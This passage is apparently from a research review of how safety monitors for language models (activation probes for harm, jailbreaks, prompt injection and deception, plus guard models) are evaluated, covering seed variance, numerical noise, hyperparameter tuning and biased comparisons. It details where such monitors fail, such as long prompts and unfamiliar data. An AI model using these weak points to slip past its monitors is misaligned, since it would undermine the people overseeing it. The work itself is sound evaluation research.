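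Their MultiMax probes use the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, so one unusual token in a very long prompt can trigger a false alarm. Some versions varied so much between seeds that the researchers moved them to a separate chart. One version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts in the test, even though it used the seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100.

### Guard models

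Studies of guard models have usually used only three to five seeds. Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER with three seeds on each of three public datasets and tested every version on all three datasets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) does the same for LR-GUARD, a faster guard that learns from ARBITER. The table gives the standard deviation of F1 on prompt classification, with ARBITER before the slash and LR-GUARD after it.

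| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 1.05 |
| ToxicChat | 1.08 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.42 |

ARBITER's deviations range from 0.10 to 1.08 points and LR-GUARD's from 0.15 to 1.05. Both guards also pick out the words that make a prompt harmful, and their F1 on that harder task varies more, by up to 2.32 points for ARBITER and 2.72 for LR-GUARD.

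ARBITER's deviations, which Islam and colleagues describe as low, are small compared with the differences between good and bad guards but larger than some of the leads in the same paper. ARBITER leads the next model by 0.08 points on WildGuardMix, where its deviation is 0.20, and by 0.09 on ToxicChat, where its deviation is 0.39. Averaging three runs reduces this noise by a factor of only about 1.7, so neither lead is distinguishable from a tie.

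The seed can also change which of the two guards scores higher. On WildGuardMix, the three-seed averages are 89.10 for ARBITER and 88.87 for LR-GUARD. With seed 32, LR-GUARD scored 89.09, and ARBITER's single-run score of 88.87 apparently comes from the same seed. A paper that reported only that seed would have ranked LR-GUARD first. But on ToxicChat, LR-GUARD leads by 83.69 to 82.30, a gap of 1.39 points that is large compared with deviations of about 0.4.

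Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 1.26.

Sandoval and Topcu examined how seed variation affects a deployment decision. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 with five seeds on the same 480 labelled examples, drawn from traffic that included a new campaign of disinformation requests. To pass the deployment gate, a classifier needed a recall of at least 76.05% and an FPR of at most 6.92%. Each limit was five percentage points worse than the system's performance before the campaign.

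| Test set | Recall across seeds | FPR across seeds | Seeds that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,820 items, 573 of them harmful | 80.3–85.2% | 6.5–8.5% | 1 of 5 |
| 300 items, 47 of them harmful | 74.5–80.9% | 4.7–5.5% | 4 of 5 |

On the larger test set, four of the five classifiers, each trained with a different seed, failed because they flagged too many harmless items. A developer who trained once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting a classifier that passed. On the 300-item set, four of the same five classifiers passed, and the other caught 35 of the 47 harmful items when it needed 36.

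At least three of the five classifiers must have passed the small test and failed the large one. A developer with only the small test set could easily have deployed one of them.

Sandoval and Topcu then added a regularised linear probe that reads the fine-tuned guard's activations and overturns verdicts that are probably wrong. With the probe, all five seeds passed on the larger test set, and the standard deviation of recall fell from 1.9 points to 0.4. But average recall fell by about three points as the FPR came down. The experiment covers only one campaign, so the pass rates may not be typical.

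### Larger variation on unfamiliar data

Scores tend to vary more when the training and test data come from different sources. In the table for ARBITER and LR-GUARD, the deviations average 0.34 points when both come from the same dataset and 0.56 when they don't. But the versions trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis 2.0 have the smallest deviations of all.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a much larger contrast in probes that detect whether an answer is factually correct. They used regularised logistic regression on the activations of 11 language models, with three seeds that controlled the data splits. For ten of the models, the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.02 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for two models,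 Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. A single result is almost uninformative with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is 40% of the distance between chance (0.5) and perfect detection (1.0).

The likely explanation is geometric. A linear probe scores an example by how far its activations lie along a direction w. The probe works on a new dataset if w points roughly the same way as the difference in activations between that dataset's correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues compared the directions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and HaluEval, a set of true and invented answers. The cosine between them was 0.08 in absolute value, so they were almost perpendicular. When the directions are this far apart, a slight turn of w can move the AUROC on the new dataset above or below 0.5. A new training split may turn w this way without affecting the probe's accuracy on the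 original dataset.

These probes have a convex loss, so the initial weights can't cause the variation. A developer who uses a linear probe removes nearly all the variation from initial weights but can still get a very unstable score on unfamiliar data. The results may not carry over exactly to detectors of harm or deception, since factual correctness is a different target.

### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

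When a seed gives an unusually high score, a developer needs to know whether the classifier is better or was only lucky with the test examples. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) summarises the best-known evidence, which comes from image classifiers. In a 2021 study, Picard trained the same network with 50 seeds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points, and the best seed beat the worst by 0.5 points, which is about the range expected from 50 draws from a normal distribution.

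Jordan (2023) tested whether seeds that did better on one set of test images also did better on a second set. The correlation between the two scores was only 3.1%. If the scores on both sets have the same spread, a seed that leads by one point on the first set should lead by about 0.03 points on the second. Roughly 97% of the variation between seeds came from luck with particular test examples.

A short calculation shows how scores can vary this much when the classifiers are equally good. Suppose that a share q of all possible training runs would flag a particular prompt. The variance of one run's verdict on that prompt is then q(1 − q). Suppose also that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among prompts that 70% of runs flag, 70% are in fact harmful. A random run then gets such a prompt wrong with probability

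q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

This is twice the variance. If errors on different prompts are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on n prompts is

√(error rate / 2n)

For a guard with a 10% error rate and a test set of 1,700 prompts, about the size of WildGuardMix's, this gives √(0.10 / 3,400) = 0.0054, or about half a percentage point. ARBITER's observed deviation on WildGuardMix was 0.20 F1 points. F1 and accuracy aren't exactly comparable, but a deviation this small is no reason to think any of the three seeds is really better than the others.

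However, Jordan's finding doesn't hold for every measure of performance. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured certified robustness, the share of test images for which software can prove that no small change to the image would alter the network's answer. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness at one size of change. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, which forced the accuracies together and somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but the variation in robustness is still very large.

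The differences in robustness between seeds were also mostly real, rather than a result of which images were tested. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and found a correlation of more than 96% between the networks' robustness scores on them. In a second experiment, on detecting frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 31% for some sizes of change. Training rewarded accuracy but not robustness, so robustness was probably free to vary from seed to seed.

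A safety classifier may have similar blind spots. Training on short prompts does little to constrain how a probe handles very long ones, so seeds may differ there in ways that persist on new data. The fine-tuned guards in Sandoval and Topcu may be an example of such persistent differences. Their average recall was 82.5% on a pool of 3,420 items, 678 of them harmful. If the seeds differed only by independent chance on each item, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.825 × 0.175 / 678), or 1.5 points, for recall and at most 0.5 points for the FPR. The observed standard deviations were 1.9 and 0.8 points. The seeds may have produced guards with different balances between catching harmful items and flagging harmless ones, but five runs are too few to be sure.

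Le and Cao's split-half test would help settle such cases. A developer with many seeds can divide the test set at random, score every seed on both halves and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. Searching for a good seed could yield a better classifier if the correlation is high, but is a waste of time if it is near zero.

Le and Cao object to picking the seed with the highest certified robustness, arguing that this tunes the seed as a hyperparameter on the same results the researcher will report. The objection doesn't apply to Kramár and colleagues, who chose their seeds on validation data. But if seeds differ only by luck, even a sound selection procedure gains almost nothing.

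### Numerical noise with the seed fixed

A trained probe can also classify the same prompt differently when the seed and weights stay the same. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts it processes at once. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations on a busy server than on a quiet one.

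Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and numerical precision affected the classifications that 768 linear and MLP probes gave to the same examples. The probes covered three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some read the last token of the prompt, and others read a token from the model's reply.

| Token that the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Changed where the generated text was the same | Changed where the generated text differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
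|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 points, so numerical noise is negligible for a probe of this kind. By the 20th generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, mainly because the text itself had changed. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that word may differ. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of the examples. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

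Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they go in both directions. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed one way and 6,813 the other, so the probe's accuracy barely moved. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points. This kind of noise therefore has fairly little effect on a published accuracy figure, but a user whose conversation is near the threshold may get a different verdict on a second attempt. Khatri suggests that developers who need stable verdicts on generated text run the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe.

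Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Safety probes often have to separate more similar examples at a very low false positive rate, and Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict may also be sensitive, since a rounding difference early in the reasoning could change the text that leads to the verdict.

With the seed fixed, a complete second training run of Khatri's probes on the same stored activations reproduced all 7,776 scores exactly. Training is less repeatable for large networks. Khatri cites earlier studies in which numerical differences during training produced about as much variation as a new seed did. Publishing the seed of a fine-tuned guard therefore does not guarantee that another team can reproduce its score.

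## Hyperparameter tuning and unequally tuned baselines

Changing the random seed usually changes a guard model's F1 by about a point or less, but moving a probe to a different layer or token can change its accuracy by more than 40 points. Developers search over these settings, and the search usually produces a better classifier. It can also make a comparison misleading if they search thoroughly for one method and not at all for the other.

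### The size of an ordinary search

A probe has three main settings: the layer, the pooling rule or token position, and the regularisation strength λ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) swept all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared three pooling rules. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) tried seven regularisation strengths for probes that predict whether a model will answer a reasoning problem correctly. A full grid over these options would have 32 × 3 × 7 = 672 configurations, or 3,360 training runs with five-fold cross-validation.

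The settings usually tuned for a guard model are the learning rate, the size of the LoRA adapter, the number of epochs (passes over the training data) and the checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training. If each of NVIDIA's ten runs had lasted three epochs and saved four checkpoints per epoch, the search would have produced 120 candidate classifiers. Choosing among checkpoints is also a search, which is easy to forget because saving them takes almost no extra compute.

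### Layer and token position

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards) and prompt injection. Fomin tested each probe on a whole dataset left out of its training. After the user's message, the chat software adds a few fixed tokens that open the assistant's turn. Fomin compared probes on the last token of the user's message with probes on the last fixed token, four places later. The table gives accuracy in percent.

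| Held-out dataset | Layer 31, end of message | Layer 31, just before reply | Layer 27, end of message | Layer 27, just before reply | Layer 25, end of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8 | 65.0 | 44.8 | 65.0 | 44.5 |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 71.4 | 29.1 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 72.1 |
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 63.1 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 49.8 | 14.2 |
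| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Weighted average of 17 datasets | 81.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |

At layer 31, moving the probe four tokens gains 22 points on HarmBench and loses 42 on LLMail, while the average falls by only three. On BIPIA, accuracy drops from 59.9% at layer 27 to 14.2% at layer 25. These figures all use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so part of the change may come from shifted scores rather than from a worse ranking.

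*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) suggests why it matters where a probe reads activations. In tests on 15 language models, activations at the end of the request mostly reflected its wording, whereas those just before the reply reflected whether the model was about to refuse. Models often refuse plainly harmful requests, which would help a probe on HarmBench at the later position, but they have less reason to refuse an email containing a hidden instruction.

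The best pooling rule also depends on the task. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's answer could have serious consequences, and for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774 with logistic regression, while the two last-token probes scored about 0.69. On unfamiliar sycophancy examples, a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the averaging probes scored lowest. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

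### Ties between settings

Candidate settings often score too similarly on validation data to choose between them. When Bajwa and Poesio searched for the best layer for a deception probe, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose the earliest of the highest-scoring layers. Choosing the latest would have produced a different probe with an equally good validation score.

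Mishra and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule on regularisation. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless training examples, their linear probes reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every strength they tried. The strengths still give very different probes. If λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and every example gets a probability near 0.5. For n harmful and n harmless examples, setting the derivative of the regularised loss to zero then gives

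w ≈ (n / 4λ) · (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activation vectors of the harmful and harmless examples. The probe simply points from one average to the other. With a small λ, the examples that are hardest to separate have more influence on the direction.

When several settings tie for the best score, a program that takes the first one in its list may pick the strongest regularisation, as it did here. Mishra and colleagues instead broke ties by lowest log-loss, then weakest regularisation, then the middle layer. They compared the two rules on harmful requests reworded to look harmless and harmless requests reworded to look alarming. Each threshold allowed as many false alarms as the language model's own refusals did.

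| Token position | Harmful prompts caught, authors' rule | Harmful prompts caught, first maximum |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Just before the reply | 40.3% | 47.9% |

The 47.9% is the highest figure among the study's 38 activation-based classifiers, but Mishra and colleagues report it only as a sensitivity check. The probe behind it also follows the model's own refusals much more closely than the probe from the authors' rule does. On their measure of this dependence, where 0 means none, the first probe scores 0.44 and the second 0.25, while the model's own refusal probability scores 0.49. A developer who wants an independent check on the model might therefore prefer the probe from the authors' rule, even though it catches less.

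### How an untuned baseline flatters a new method

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each averages 0.90 across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A developer tries 20 settings for the new method and one arbitrary setting for the old. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the chosen version of the new method has an average true accuracy of 0.9155. On average, it beats the old method by 1.55 percentage points, and the lead will persist on a fresh test set.

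A clean test set or nested cross-validation can correct selection bias but can't remove a lead that comes from unequal tuning, because the tuned classifier really is better than the untuned one. The error is crediting the method with an advantage that came from the hyperparameter search.

In addition to their cyber-misuse experiments, Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics, using activations from Gemma-2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814. Ordinary logistic regression, with results taken from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), reached 0.944, and the best new designs reached 0.975. The paper's table gives 0.951 and 0.983 for the last two figures, perhaps because it covers nine datasets rather than the twelve mentioned in the text. With either set of figures, the new designs lead the in-house linear probe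 by 16 or 17 points but ordinary logistic regression by only about three.

Kramár and colleagues blame their training setup, whose learning rate, batch size and regularisation they had tuned for probes with at least 10 or 100 times more parameters. The linear probe may have stopped learning too early. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 training steps, and its optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight could move much more than 0.1. Small changes in several layers of a larger probe can multiply together, but a linear probe has only one layer.

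The weakness would have been easy to miss on some data. The linear probe scored 0.97 on each of the three news datasets in the table, about the same as logistic regression. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the probe scored 0.67, while logistic regression scored 0.99.

Kramár and colleagues used the stronger logistic regression as the linear reference in their charts. But in the same appendix, they use the weak probe to argue that architecture matters more than the seed. The best architecture beat the weak probe by 0.109, ten times the average gain from picking the best seed. The new designs' lead over logistic regression is only about three times that gain, although the two comparisons summarise the datasets differently. The linear probes in the main cyber experiment may also have been undertuned, since the paper lists a single learning rate and regularisation setting for its probes.

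### Stronger baselines for activation probes

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much a strong baseline can change the assessment of a new technique. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Fomin reports that Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on these features with probes on raw activations across 113 tasks, and that the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse in 98% of settings.

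Fomin's own comparison on Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with an average held-out accuracy of 81.8% for raw activations and 74.5% for sparse-autoencoder features. The raw probe used layer 31, while the autoencoder probe used layer 27, the deepest layer with an available autoencoder. This difference didn't cause the gap, since a raw probe at layer 27 scored 82.3%. On Gemma-3-27B, however, autoencoder features scored higher, at 76.2% compared with 68.3% for raw activations. Fomin also tested a small neural network on Llama. It scored 80.1% with one fixed set of training settings, and it's unclear whether more tuning would have put it ahead of logistic regression.

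Mishra and colleagues matched their baselines more carefully. They trained text classifiers on the same examples as the probes and chose the settings by the same rule, including how to break ties. One baseline used word counts, and others used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small general-purpose text model. The results on the reworded prompts, with 2,000 examples per class, at the end of the request, were as follows.

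| Input | Classifier | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's activations | Logistic regression | 0.809 |
| Language model's activations | Small neural network | 0.809 |
| Sentence embeddings | Logistic regression | 0.794 |
| Sentence embeddings | Small neural network | 0.811 |
| Word counts | Logistic regression | 0.75 |

The activation probes had almost no advantage over classifiers that used sentence embeddings, though they would seem clearly better if word counts were the only baseline. With 500 examples per class, the embedding classifier was ahead, at 0.80 against 0.77 for the best activation-based method. The activations had a clear benefit only on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where the linear probe beat the matching embedding classifier by 0.11 in AUROC and was ahead in all 15 models.

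### Automated search for probe designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. In the final comparison on cyber misuse, the last AlphaEvolve design had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe.

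AlphaEvolve's search used feedback that was not used to select the other designs. Kramár and colleagues chose seeds and thresholds using only short prompts, but AlphaEvolve's objective included errors on long prompts containing attacks. The paper is inconsistent about whether the objective also included harmless long prompts. The main text says it left them out, but the appendix gives their false positive rate a weight of 40. Neither description of the objective includes jailbreaks.

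| Test result | Attention probe | Early AlphaEvolve design | Final AlphaEvolve design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.11% | 1.72% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% |

The search had access to long attacks but not to jailbreaks, and it greatly improved performance on long attacks while making it worse on jailbreaks. Stricter thresholds may explain part of the decline on jailbreaks, since the AlphaEvolve probes also flagged slightly fewer ordinary short prompts.

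Kramár and colleagues argue that the extra feedback did not significantly contaminate their results, because the AlphaEvolve design also performed well on the public datasets. But those datasets don't test generalization from short to long prompts, and the original attention probe performed equally well on them. The public results are therefore little evidence of whether the gain on long prompts would have appeared without long prompts in the objective.

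Kramár and colleagues also tailored their hand-made designs to cope with long prompts. The best of these performed about as well as the final design from AlphaEvolve's 2,500-design search. When the researchers resampled their 100 seeds per design, their selected hand-made probe beat the final AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time.

### Guardrails as hyperparameters

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) applied automated search to the safeguards around Mistral-7B-Instruct. These were four optional safety instructions and a harm classifier with three filter modes, which gave 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations. Abdulkadir scored all 48 on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna, a standard tuning program, then ran 24 trials on ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir rescored the best five configurations on the full sets.

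Optuna found configurations about as good as the best in the grid. Its trials took 720 model responses, compared with 7,200 for the grid, and the rescoring added another 750. But with only ten prompts of each kind, a single response changes a success rate by ten percentage points.

Even 50 prompts gave noisy results. The "mild" filter blocks a response when the classifier's harm score is at least 0.5, and the "strict" filter only at 0.8 or above, so the strict filter blocks less. Yet without safety instructions, malware prompts succeeded 44% of the time under the mild filter and 38% under the strict one. The difference is three prompts out of 50, and the model generates its responses partly at random.

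A deeper problem with the objective is that the same classifier filters the responses and judges the results. If the judge also uses a cut-off of 0.5, no response that gets past the mild filter can count as harmful. The 44% must then consist of standard refusals that the classifier flagged because of the harmful prompts next to them. A search could lower this number without making the system safer. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the metrics share blind spots. The study also set aside no prompts for a final test, so the winning configurations' scores contain selection bias.

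### How much a larger search helps

If a search draws its settings at random, the real and spurious parts of the winner's lead both grow in proportion to c(k), which is 2.51 for 100 candidates and about 3.5 for 2,500. Going from 100 to 2,500 candidates therefore increases both parts by about 40%.

Most developers find a promising region and then try small variations within it, rather than searching at random. The true differences within that region are smaller, but the validation noise is just as large. In the earlier worked example, luck made up 31% of the winner's lead. If a second round compares 20 refinements whose true standard deviation is 0.003 instead of 0.01, luck makes up 83% of the lead. The winner then appears 1.4 points better than the average refinement but is only 0.2 points better.

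Kramár and colleagues believe that lucky seeds partly caused a large early drop in validation error during the AlphaEvolve run, and they found that test performance improved less than validation performance. They reduced the noise by training each candidate with several seeds, and they recommend tracking additional measures that the search doesn't optimise.

A small validation set can make even a short search unreliable. Vera had 200 problems for each combination of model and benchmark, which left 40 for validation. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, the AUROC of a useless probe would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The scores for the seven regularisation strengths share some of this noise, but a difference of a few hundredths between them would still mean little.

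### What equal tuning requires

A fair comparison gives each method the same search budget, measured in either trials or computing time. An equal number of trials favours methods that take more computing time to train, and equal computing time favours those that take less. The ranking of methods can also change with the size of the budget, as it did in the sentiment experiment in *Show Your Work*. Reporting the expected best result at several budgets avoids having to choose a single budget.

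Manual tuning counts towards the budget too. For their comparison with prompted Gemini models, Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to the original classification prompt. None had both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the original, so they kept it. Nine prompts are far fewer than 2,500 probe designs, but the check makes it less likely that the baseline did worse because of a poorly written prompt.

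The methods also need the same selection data, and each should choose its own best settings on it. Bajwa and Poesio chose their detection layers with a probe based on the difference between class averages, then reused those layers for logistic regression, which they acknowledge favours the difference probe. Logistic regression still did better on unfamiliar deception and high-stakes data, so the bias can't explain those results, but it could have contributed to the difference probe's win on sycophancy. Fomin chose the layer and token position for several models by their accuracy on the held-out datasets, which turned those datasets into validation data. Fomin concludes that held-out scores are much lower than ordinary cross-validation suggests, and this selection probably made the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

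The developer should fix the selection rule before seeing any test results. The rule should specify the range of settings, the score used to choose between them and how to treat ties, as the rule in Mishra and colleagues does. Vera also reports results for a set of layers fixed in advance, which is a useful check. The developer should also state the final settings clearly. Fomin, for example, gives the regularisation setting as C = 1.0 in the methods section, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, but as 0.1 for the main probe in a footnote.

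## Undeclared choices in building and scoring a classifier

A tuning rule covers only the choices a developer recognises as settings. The developer also has to decide whether an evasive answer counts as deceptive, which datasets go into an average, how to word the prompts that train a probe, and what to do when a guard model outputs neither "safe" nor "unsafe". Several answers are often defensible, and the developer may choose between them after seeing some of the results.

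### How a single analysis can be biased

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs only one analysis can get a biased result, if different data would have led to a different analysis. They distinguish four procedures, using y for the data, T for the statistic that the researcher computes, and φ for all the choices about coding, excluding and comparing the data.

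| Procedure | Notation | Equivalent for a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Only one test is possible | T(y) | The test set can be scored in only one way |
| Choices fixed before seeing the data | T(y; φ) | A written rule settles how to label ambiguous prompts |
| One test, with details that depend on the data | T(y; φ(y)) | The developer looks at the results, picks a labelling rule and computes one score |
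| Many tests, with the best one reported | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The developer computes a score under every rule and reports the highest |

The last procedure is often called fishing. Gelman and Loken think researchers mostly follow the third but mistake it for the second because they computed only one result.

The main example in "The Garden of Forking Paths" is a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when the questions concern a topic their party cares about. An effect only among men, who might be more ideological, would fit the theory, and so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide how to treat independents. Each pattern in the data suggests one sensible analysis, so the researcher never needs to try a second.

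In *False-positive psychology* (2011), which reports simulations and two experiments, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had already shown that a researcher with enough undisclosed flexibility is often more likely to find a false effect than to correctly find none, which means a false positive rate above 50% instead of the nominal 5%. Their results concern researchers who use their flexibility to reach a significant result, whereas Gelman and Loken's argument also covers researchers who never look for one.

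The distinction is easy to miss. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, the economics student Michael Wiebe asks whether the mathematics example is just multiple testing. A small calculation shows why the number of tests run doesn't matter. Suppose a guard model gets 162 of 180 clear-cut prompts right and flags each of 20 ambiguous prompts with probability one half. It gets an average of 10 of the 20 right under any labelling rule fixed in advance, for an average accuracy of 172/200, or 86.0%.

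Now suppose the developer first reads the guard's verdicts on the ambiguous prompts. If the guard flagged 13 of them, the developer finds the case for calling them harmful persuasive and labels all 20 that way. If it had flagged seven, the developer would have found the opposite case persuasive. The expected number of correct verdicts on the 20 prompts is then

10 + 10 · C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ = 11.76

This raises the expected accuracy to 86.9%. A developer who computed the score under both rules and reported the higher one would get the same figure.

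A real guard probably treats similar prompts alike, which makes the choice of labels matter more. If it flags 18 of the 20 ambiguous prompts, its accuracy is 90% when those prompts are labelled harmful and 82% when they are labelled harmless. A developer who picks the harmful label to get the higher score has chosen a definition of harm to suit the guard. A fresh test set would not reveal this, because the 90% would hold up on new prompts labelled by the same rule.

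Gelman and Loken add that multiplicity would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurement error were small. Studies of safety classifiers vary a great deal in the size of both the differences and the test set.

### The prompts that train a deception probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured the effect of one easily overlooked choice. They trained probes with "instruction pairs", a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The language model processes the same factual statement twice as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The researchers then train a logistic regression classifier to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't just learn whether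 the statement is true.

The default pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. Natarajan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce 57 pairs. Sixteen target a type of deception, such as white lies or concealment, and seven are controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. The other 34, including the default, are different wordings of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

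The team trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with various combinations of instruction pair, training facts, layer and tokens. An analysis of variance then split the variation in AUROC between these choices. Let xᵢ be the AUROC of probe i and m the average of all the probes. If nₐ probes use option a and average mₐ, the share of variance that a choice explains is

Σₐ nₐ(mₐ − m)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)²

The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

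| Choice | Options | Share of variance, Gemma | Share of variance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | Up to 57 | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 3 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 12 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Not explained by these | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The results were similar on two models, so the prompt's importance is probably not peculiar to Gemma. But these shares of the variance depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, leaving out the early layers, where probes often do worse. If adding early layers made the variance due to layers ten times larger, the total variance would rise from 100 units to 124.3. The prompt's share would then fall to 57% and the layer's would rise to 22%, even though changing the prompt would affect the score as much as before.

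The range of prompts matters in the same way. If the analysis included the seven control pairs, part of the 70.6% comes from probes that nobody would use to detect deception.

Other work confirms that the small shares of variance don't generalise. The choice of tokens explains only 0.6% of the variance here, but in Fomin's work, moving a probe by four tokens changed its accuracy on one dataset by 42 points. The variance result still shows that an instruction pair deserves at least as much scrutiny as a layer. Even the default pair varies within the paper, whose main text has "deceptive person" where its list of prompts has "dishonest person".

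### How much of the gain from matched prompts is real

Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the layer, tokens and training facts, and compared three ways of choosing a prompt on ten deception datasets.

| Probe | How the researchers chose the prompt | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Taken from earlier work | 0.689 |
| Best average | Best on validation samples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
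| Best for each dataset | Best deception-type prompt on that dataset's own results | 0.797 |

The second method's gain of 0.032 is the fairest estimate of what a developer can expect from choosing one prompt for general use, but it has some weaknesses. One passage describes the probe as the best on average across all the datasets, which would mean the 0.721 partly reflects selection on test data. The validation set also took 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples from AI Liar, a dataset listed with 54 samples. If the 54 includes those 50, only four were left for evaluation.

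The 0.797 is an upper limit that depends on knowing the test results, and Natarajan and colleagues call it a "post-hoc oracle analysis". To help separate skill from luck, they split each dataset in half at random, picked the best of the 16 deception-type probes on one half and checked its rank on the other. Over ten splits per dataset, the chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.69.

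The check reports ranks but no AUROC for the chosen probe on the second half, so the real gain has to be estimated. Half a dataset has twice the noise variance of the whole. If the scores on the two halves have correlation ρ, noise therefore accounts for this share of the variance in the full-dataset scores:

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) = 0.31 / 1.69 = 18%

As in the earlier formula for selection bias, about the same share of the winner's lead over the average candidate should be due to luck. If the average deception-type probe scores about the same as the default, roughly 0.02 of the 0.108 gain is spurious and 0.09 is real, which would still put the matched probes well ahead of the best single probe. This estimate is rough because it treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one and averages over very different datasets.

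| Dataset | Default AUROC | Best AUROC | Correlation between halves | Estimated noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.74 | 15% |
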